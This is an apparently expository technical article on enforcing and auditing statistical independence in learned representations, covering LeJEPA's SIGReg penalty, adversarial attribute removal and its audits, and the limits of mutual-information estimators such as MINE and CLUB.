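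One-dimensional tests are enough in principle because two distributions are equal if all their one-dimensional projections are equal (the Cramér–Wold theorem). Balestriero and LeCun illustrate this with an X-shaped distribution. Let z₁ be a standard Gaussian variable, and let z₂ equal z₁ or −z₁ with equal probability. Both features are standard Gaussians, they are uncorrelated, and knowing one does not change the expected value of the other. A covariance penalty would not detect the dependence, and neither would ADM without probe networks. But the projection onto the diagonal, (z₁ + z₂)/√2, is exactly zero half of the time, so it is not Gaussian.

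### Independent in every rotation

The density of an isotropic Gaussian factorises across features, so the features are mutually independent. They stay independent after any rotation, which is why linear ICA cannot separate Gaussian sources.

The rest of LeJEPA's loss does not fix the axes either, because applying the same rotation to the embeddings of both views leaves the distance between them unchanged. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) also uses the fact that the expected value of SIGReg is the same after any rotation. So even if training reached its target exactly, nothing in the loss would make one feature represent colour and another shape. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet cannot show this, because the probe can undo any rotation.

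### LeJEPA in practice

With unlimited data and directions, SIGReg is zero only for an isotropic Gaussian. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which uses SIGReg to learn a predictive model from video pixels, also states this. SIGReg is much less informative when computed on a training batch. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 examples with 64 features that filled only 48 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. All of these batches passed the test for an isotropic Gaussian, as did 90% of those that filled only 32 dimensions.

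More directions did not help, and Das and Chaudhari explain why. When d features fill only r dimensions equally, the variance along a random direction differs from one direction to the next, by an amount whose own variance is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

The variance of N values sampled from a true Gaussian fluctuates by about 2/N by chance. For d = 64 and r = 48, the two quantities are 0.010 and 0.008 with a batch of 256, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from noise. With a batch of 1,024, the second quantity falls to 0.002 and the test rejects the collapsed batches. Neither quantity depends on the number of directions.

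The features of trained LeJEPA encoders also deviate from the target distribution, an isotropic Gaussian. They vary more in some directions than in others, and the length of a photograph's feature vector depends on its direction. The agreement term causes much of this deviation. If both views of a photograph have feature vectors of length ρ, and D measures how much their directions disagree, the photograph contributes ρ²D to the loss. Suppose two photographs have D = 0.1 and D = 0.4, and one must have vectors of length 1 and the other vectors of length 2. Their total contribution is 0.8 if the first photograph has the longer vectors and 1.7 if the second does. Training therefore gives shorter vectors to ambiguous photographs, whose views disagree most.

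Das and Chaudhari then tested whether enforcing independence between length and direction is worthwhile. They replaced SIGReg with separate penalties that push the lengths and directions towards the distributions they would have in an isotropic Gaussian, both with and without a third penalty on the dependence between the two. Each figure below is an average of three runs on ImageNet-100.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Dependence between length and direction |
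|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% | 86.8 |
| lengths and directions, with independence | 80.0% | 18.7 |
| lengths and directions, without independence | 81.0% | 114.7 |

The version with the most dependence was the most accurate, and a refined form of it, PolarReg, reached 82.4% accuracy. Its features still cannot collapse. If the lengths and directions have the right distributions, every eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix is within 2/√d of 1, or between 0.875 and 1.125 for 256 features. The features are then almost uncorrelated and have nearly equal variances, which is close to what Barlow Twins and VICReg aim for, but they need not be independent.

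Other successors also relax the Gaussian target. *UR-JEPA* (2026) argues that SIGReg makes the features fill every available dimension even when the data have fewer, and instead sets a lower number of dimensions. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) trains on two kinds of data at once and uses a Gaussian target in which the features of one kind are correlated with those of the other.

On the full ImageNet, Balestriero and LeCun report 79% for LeJEPA with ViT-H, a very large vision transformer. Vision transformers are networks that process an image as a set of patches. Das and Chaudhari compare smaller vision transformers. ViT-L is larger than ViT-B. VISReg is another variant of LeJEPA.

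| Method | Encoder | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | ViT-B | 100 | 72.1% |
| PolarReg | ViT-B | 100 | 75.5% |
| VISReg | ViT-B | 400 | 75.7% |
| PolarReg | ViT-B | 400 | 76.7% |
| DINO | ViT-B | 400 | 78.2% |
| iBOT | ViT-B | 400 | 79.8% |
| LeJEPA | ViT-L | 100 | 75.6% |
| PolarReg | ViT-L | 100 | 77.2% |
| VISReg | ViT-L | 400 | 77.0% |
| PolarReg | ViT-L | 400 | 78.8% |

These figures are not comparable with those for ResNet-50 because the encoders differ. With the same encoder and training length, PolarReg beats LeJEPA and VISReg. DINO and iBOT, which set no target for the distribution of their features, still beat all three on ViT-B.

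## Audits of how much dependence adversarial training leaves behind

With an ideal adversary, ADM's prediction error reaches 1 only when the features are mutually independent. But a predictor that has learned nothing and always returns zero also has an error of 1, because its targets have mean 0 and variance 1. Discriminators can fail in a similar way, as happened in some of Brakel and Bengio's separation tests.

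An adversary can also be strong enough but lag behind the encoder's updates. Suppose an encoder is meant to hide which of two groups a person belongs to. One of its features is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, and every update to the encoder swaps the signs. An adversary that learns slowly never learns either assignment and guesses correctly half of the time, even though the feature still identifies everyone's group when training stops.

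An audit can expose such failures. The auditor freezes the encoder so that the features stop changing, then trains a new detector on them from scratch or calculates a separate measure of dependence. The adversary missed any dependence that the audit finds, but a finding of no dependence is only as reliable as the new detector or measure.

### Checks on ADM's features

De Plaen and colleagues tested convergence on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, by training a ResNet-18 encoder for 100 epochs and updating the adversary 16 times for every encoder update. The prediction error approached 1, as the theory predicts. The distance correlation between single features and all the others jointly fell far below that of a baseline encoder trained to remove only linear correlation.

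The encoder apparently had no task other than to satisfy the penalty and keep its features varying, so this was an easy case.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the size of the predictors:

| Layers | Hidden units | Distance correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.035 | 0.0095 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.029 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.028 | 0.0091 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.019 | 0.0085 |
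| 2 | 64 | 0.015 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.015 | 0.0082 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.026 | 0.0090 |

Linear correlation hardly changes. If the last column is the average absolute correlation over the 10,000 validation photographs, chance alone would produce about 0.008. Distance correlation more than halves, so wider predictors seem to help mainly with nonlinear dependence. Adding a third layer made the result worse, although a deeper network can represent more complicated relations. De Plaen and colleagues suggest that deeper predictors may be harder to train, and Zollikofer and colleagues had similar trouble with them in self-supervised learning.

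The distance correlations are averages over the first 64 of the encoder's 512 features, estimated from 5,000 photographs. With a sample of that size, the standard formula would give about 0.12 for 512 independent Gaussian features, or 0.014 after squaring, although the true value is zero. The published values are labelled as unsquared, but 0.015 is too low for that unless the researchers corrected for this upward bias. If the values are squared and uncorrected, the encoders trained with the widest predictors already score close to what independent features would. A comparison with shuffled features would settle the question, but the paper does not include one.

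Distance correlation is also insensitive when it compares one feature with hundreds of others, because a single feature contributes little to the distance between two long vectors. If one Gaussian feature is an exact copy of one of 511 others, and there is no other dependence, its squared distance correlation with the 511 is only about 0.04. A freshly trained predictor would find the copy easily, but De Plaen and colleagues do not report training one on the frozen encoder, so their check is weaker than a full audit.

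### Hiding where an example came from

The most thorough audits are of adversarial training used for a related task, removing a single attribute from a representation. This task should be easier than making hundreds of features independent, because the adversary has only one known label to predict.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) uses an adversary to adapt a classifier to new data. For example, a classifier trained on labelled film reviews might have to classify unlabelled book reviews. One network predicts the label of each film review, while the adversary predicts whether a review is about a film or a book. The encoder learns features that lower the first network's error and raise the adversary's.

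A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets a single training step both improve the adversary and change the features to make its task harder. The layer passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that returns to the encoder by a negative number.

To measure how different two domains remain, Ganin and colleagues train a separate classifier on part of the data and find its error rate ε on the rest. The proxy distance is

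2(1 − 2ε)

The proxy A-distance is 0 when a classifier trained to tell two domains apart does no better than chance, and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The result depends on the kind of classifier. The theory of domain adaptation behind the measure accounts for this by requiring only that the adversary can represent every rule available to the label predictor. This may be enough for adapting a classifier, but it does not protect a private attribute against someone with a more powerful network.

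### Fresh classifiers recover hidden attributes

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training can hide a Twitter user's race, gender or age. The encoder's main task was to predict either whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels were estimates based on dialect and location. Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

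During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, with the same architecture and on the same tweets as the adversary. The table gives the attacker's accuracy on the held-out development set.

| Main task | Attribute | Encoder trained without adversary | Encoder trained with adversary |
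|---|---|---|---|
| emoji sentiment | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| mention of a user | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| mention of a user | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| mention of a user | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some but not all of the information in every case. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, while the attacker's was 56.0%. The proxy distance between the two groups is about zero when calculated from the adversary's accuracy, and 0.24 when calculated from the attacker's. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy was even higher, at 59.7%.

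Average accuracy was 56%, but some people were much easier to identify than others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the experiment ten times. At least nine of the ten attackers made the same prediction for 946 of about 10,000 tweets, and that prediction was correct for 776 of them (82%).

The researchers tried several ways to strengthen the adversary in the sentiment experiment:

- Giving it between 500 and 8,000 hidden units instead of 300 never reduced the attacker's accuracy below 56.0%.
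- Increasing the adversary's weight did not help either. At five times the normal weight, the encoder no longer learned the main task.
- Five adversaries with different random starting weights reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but two adversaries gave 57.4%. With ten, the main task again failed.

Neither restarting the adversary at intervals nor training it for a while before it influenced the encoder brought further improvement. An out-of-date adversary is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

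The encoder might also have overfit, hiding the attribute in its training tweets but not in new ones. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The attackers still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the encoder's representations of its training tweets also revealed the attribute.

Rare words may be part of the cause. Tweets that the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets they disagreed on. A rare word appears in few training steps, so the adversary has few chances to make the encoder hide what the word reveals.

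### Removing attributes without an adversary

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe adversarial removal as often incomplete and sometimes unstable. Their method replaces the adversary with HSIC. An encoder compresses a language model's representation of a text into a vector z, and a penalty reduces the HSIC between z and the attribute to be removed. A decoder rebuilds the original representation from z and the attribute.

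Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, z does not have to contain it. If z is exactly independent of the attribute and the reconstruction is perfect, z keeps all the information except the attribute. This is close to Barlow's requirement of a reversible code. The proof assumes that the remaining information is independent of the attribute. That assumption fails for real biographies, for example, where gender and profession are related, so removing every trace of gender also removes some information about profession.

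Simai and colleagues audited the results by training new nonlinear classifiers on z. In one test, the texts were short biographies of people in 28 professions, and the attribute was gender. They compared their method with Obliviator, an earlier method that also uses HSIC. With representations from the language model BERT, settings that reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, gave the following accuracies for profession:

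| Method | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simai and colleagues, without profession labels | about 74% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 61% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% |

The result was less complete for representations from LLaMA, another language model. The setting the paper highlights kept accuracy at about 81% for predicting profession but left it at about 63% for predicting gender.

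The method also worked on tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. Simai and colleagues add a shuffling test of HSIC to the new classifiers, but the classifiers are the more independent check because training already minimised HSIC. They acknowledge that their guarantee applies to the ideal solution, which training on a finite sample may not reach.

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports that methods designed to make an image generator forget a concept can block prompts for it while the concept remains in the model's internal representations.

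### How much dependence a sample can certify

A better audit would estimate the remaining dependence in bits instead of reporting how well one classifier does. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on such estimates. Consider any method that takes N observations and returns a lower bound on mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. For N of at least 50, the bound will then almost always be at most

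2 ln N + 5

The limit is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, where 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. With 5,000 observations, it is 22 nats, or 32 bits, even if the variables share thousands of bits.

A related proof shows where the logarithm comes from. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p, the distribution of real pairs, from q, the distribution of shuffled pairs. Suppose this divergence is very large.

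1. Construct a third distribution that draws from p with probability 1/N and otherwise from q. Its density is at least 1/N times that of p everywhere, so the divergence of p from it is at most ln N.
2. Draw N observations from this mixture. With probability of at least 1/4, none of them comes from p, and the sample then looks exactly like one from q.
3. A method that is reliable for the mixture must return at most ln N. Since it often cannot distinguish the mixture from q, it must usually return at most ln N for q as well.

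*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the required sample size grows exponentially with the mutual information. Certifying 20 nats this way would take about 485 million observations.

The theorem concerns proving that dependence is large. Proving that it is small, as an auditor of an independence method wants to do, is also impossible without assumptions. Suppose x has a billion equally likely values, and a random rule assigns each one a different value of y. Then x determines y, and they share about 30 bits of information. In a sample of 5,000 observations, there is about a 99% chance that no value of x appears twice. A sample without repeats looks exactly like independent data to someone who does not know the rule. An auditor can therefore rule out only dependence that is simple enough for the chosen detector to find.

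### Why a low lower bound is not enough

MINE, the estimator in Hlynsson and Wiskott's penalty, is a lower bound on mutual information when calculated exactly. Maximising a lower bound is useful for increasing mutual information, but an encoder that minimises it can reduce the estimate while the true value stays high. ADM has the same weakness because 1 minus its prediction error is a lower bound on the average squared maximal correlation, and a weak adversary makes that bound too low.

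Hlynsson and Wiskott partly guard against this by training the estimator from scratch after each round of encoder training. They argue that the estimate need not be exact as long as its gradient points in a good direction. Their method separated three signals, but the estimates can be far too low when dependence is strong. McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on Gaussian data with known mutual information, using batches of 128 observations. The CPC estimate, a lower bound on mutual information, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, here 4.85 nats.

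| True value (nats) | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

With CPC as a penalty, an encoder could reduce the true mutual information from 106 to 18 nats while lowering the penalty by only 0.03. MINE's estimates vary more with the true value, but McAllester and Stratos found them highly unstable when that value was large. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of observations.

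Their own estimator, in the last column, fits one model to x alone and another to x given y, then subtracts the second entropy estimate from the first. The result is neither a lower nor an upper bound. For shuffled pairs of news articles, where the correct answer is zero, it gave −2.4 bits. An error of that size matters little when the true value is 100 bits, but it makes the method unsuitable for confirming that almost no dependence remains.

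### An upper bound and its assumption

An upper bound would solve the problem in principle, because reducing it to zero forces the true mutual information to zero. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed

E_real[log p(y | x)] − E_shuffled[log p(y | x)]

CLUB measures how well x predicts y by averaging log p(y | x) over real pairs, then subtracts the same average over shuffled pairs. The exact formula for mutual information subtracts the average of log p(y) instead. Because p(y) is the average of p(y | x) over x, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, CLUB subtracts too little. It therefore overestimates the mutual information unless x and y are independent.

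For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5, CLUB gives 0.48 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.21 bits. At a correlation of 0.99, it gives 71 bits instead of 2.8. The bound is too loose to estimate strong dependence well, but it is still zero only when the variables are independent.

The guarantee requires the exact conditional distribution p(y | x). If an encoder adds Gaussian noise of known size to its features, their distribution given the input is known. But the distribution of one feature given another is usually unknown, so Cheng and colleagues train a network q(y | x) to approximate it. The estimate is still an upper bound if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the joint distribution q(y | x)p(x) is no larger for the real pairs than for the shuffled ones. Otherwise, the error is smaller than the divergence between p(y | x) and q(y | x).

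A poor q may not usefully satisfy either condition. If q ignores x, it gives real and shuffled pairs the same average score, so the estimate is zero however strongly x and y depend on each other. A weak adversary fails in the same way. Training alternates between q and the encoder, as in the adversarial games.

Cheng and colleagues used the penalty to separate what an image shows from the dataset it comes from. They trained on labelled digits from one dataset and tested on another. The first column below shows results for training on plain handwritten digits (MNIST) and testing on a coloured version (MNIST-M), and the second for training on photographed house numbers (SVHN) and testing on handwritten digits. Leave-one-out, another upper bound, also relies on a learned q here.

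| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | SVHN to MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| domain-adversarial training | 81.5% | 71.1% |
| MINE | 88.4% | 83.4% |
| leave-one-out | 76.2% | training failed |
| CLUB | 93.7% | 89.7% |

CLUB did best of the four, but the other upper bound did worse than MINE, so numerical stability seems to matter as well as whether the bound is upper or lower. The comparison with domain-adversarial training is less direct because that method uses a different framework. These figures measure classification accuracy on the second dataset. The paper does not report training a new detector on the frozen representations, so it is unknown how much dependence CLUB left in them.
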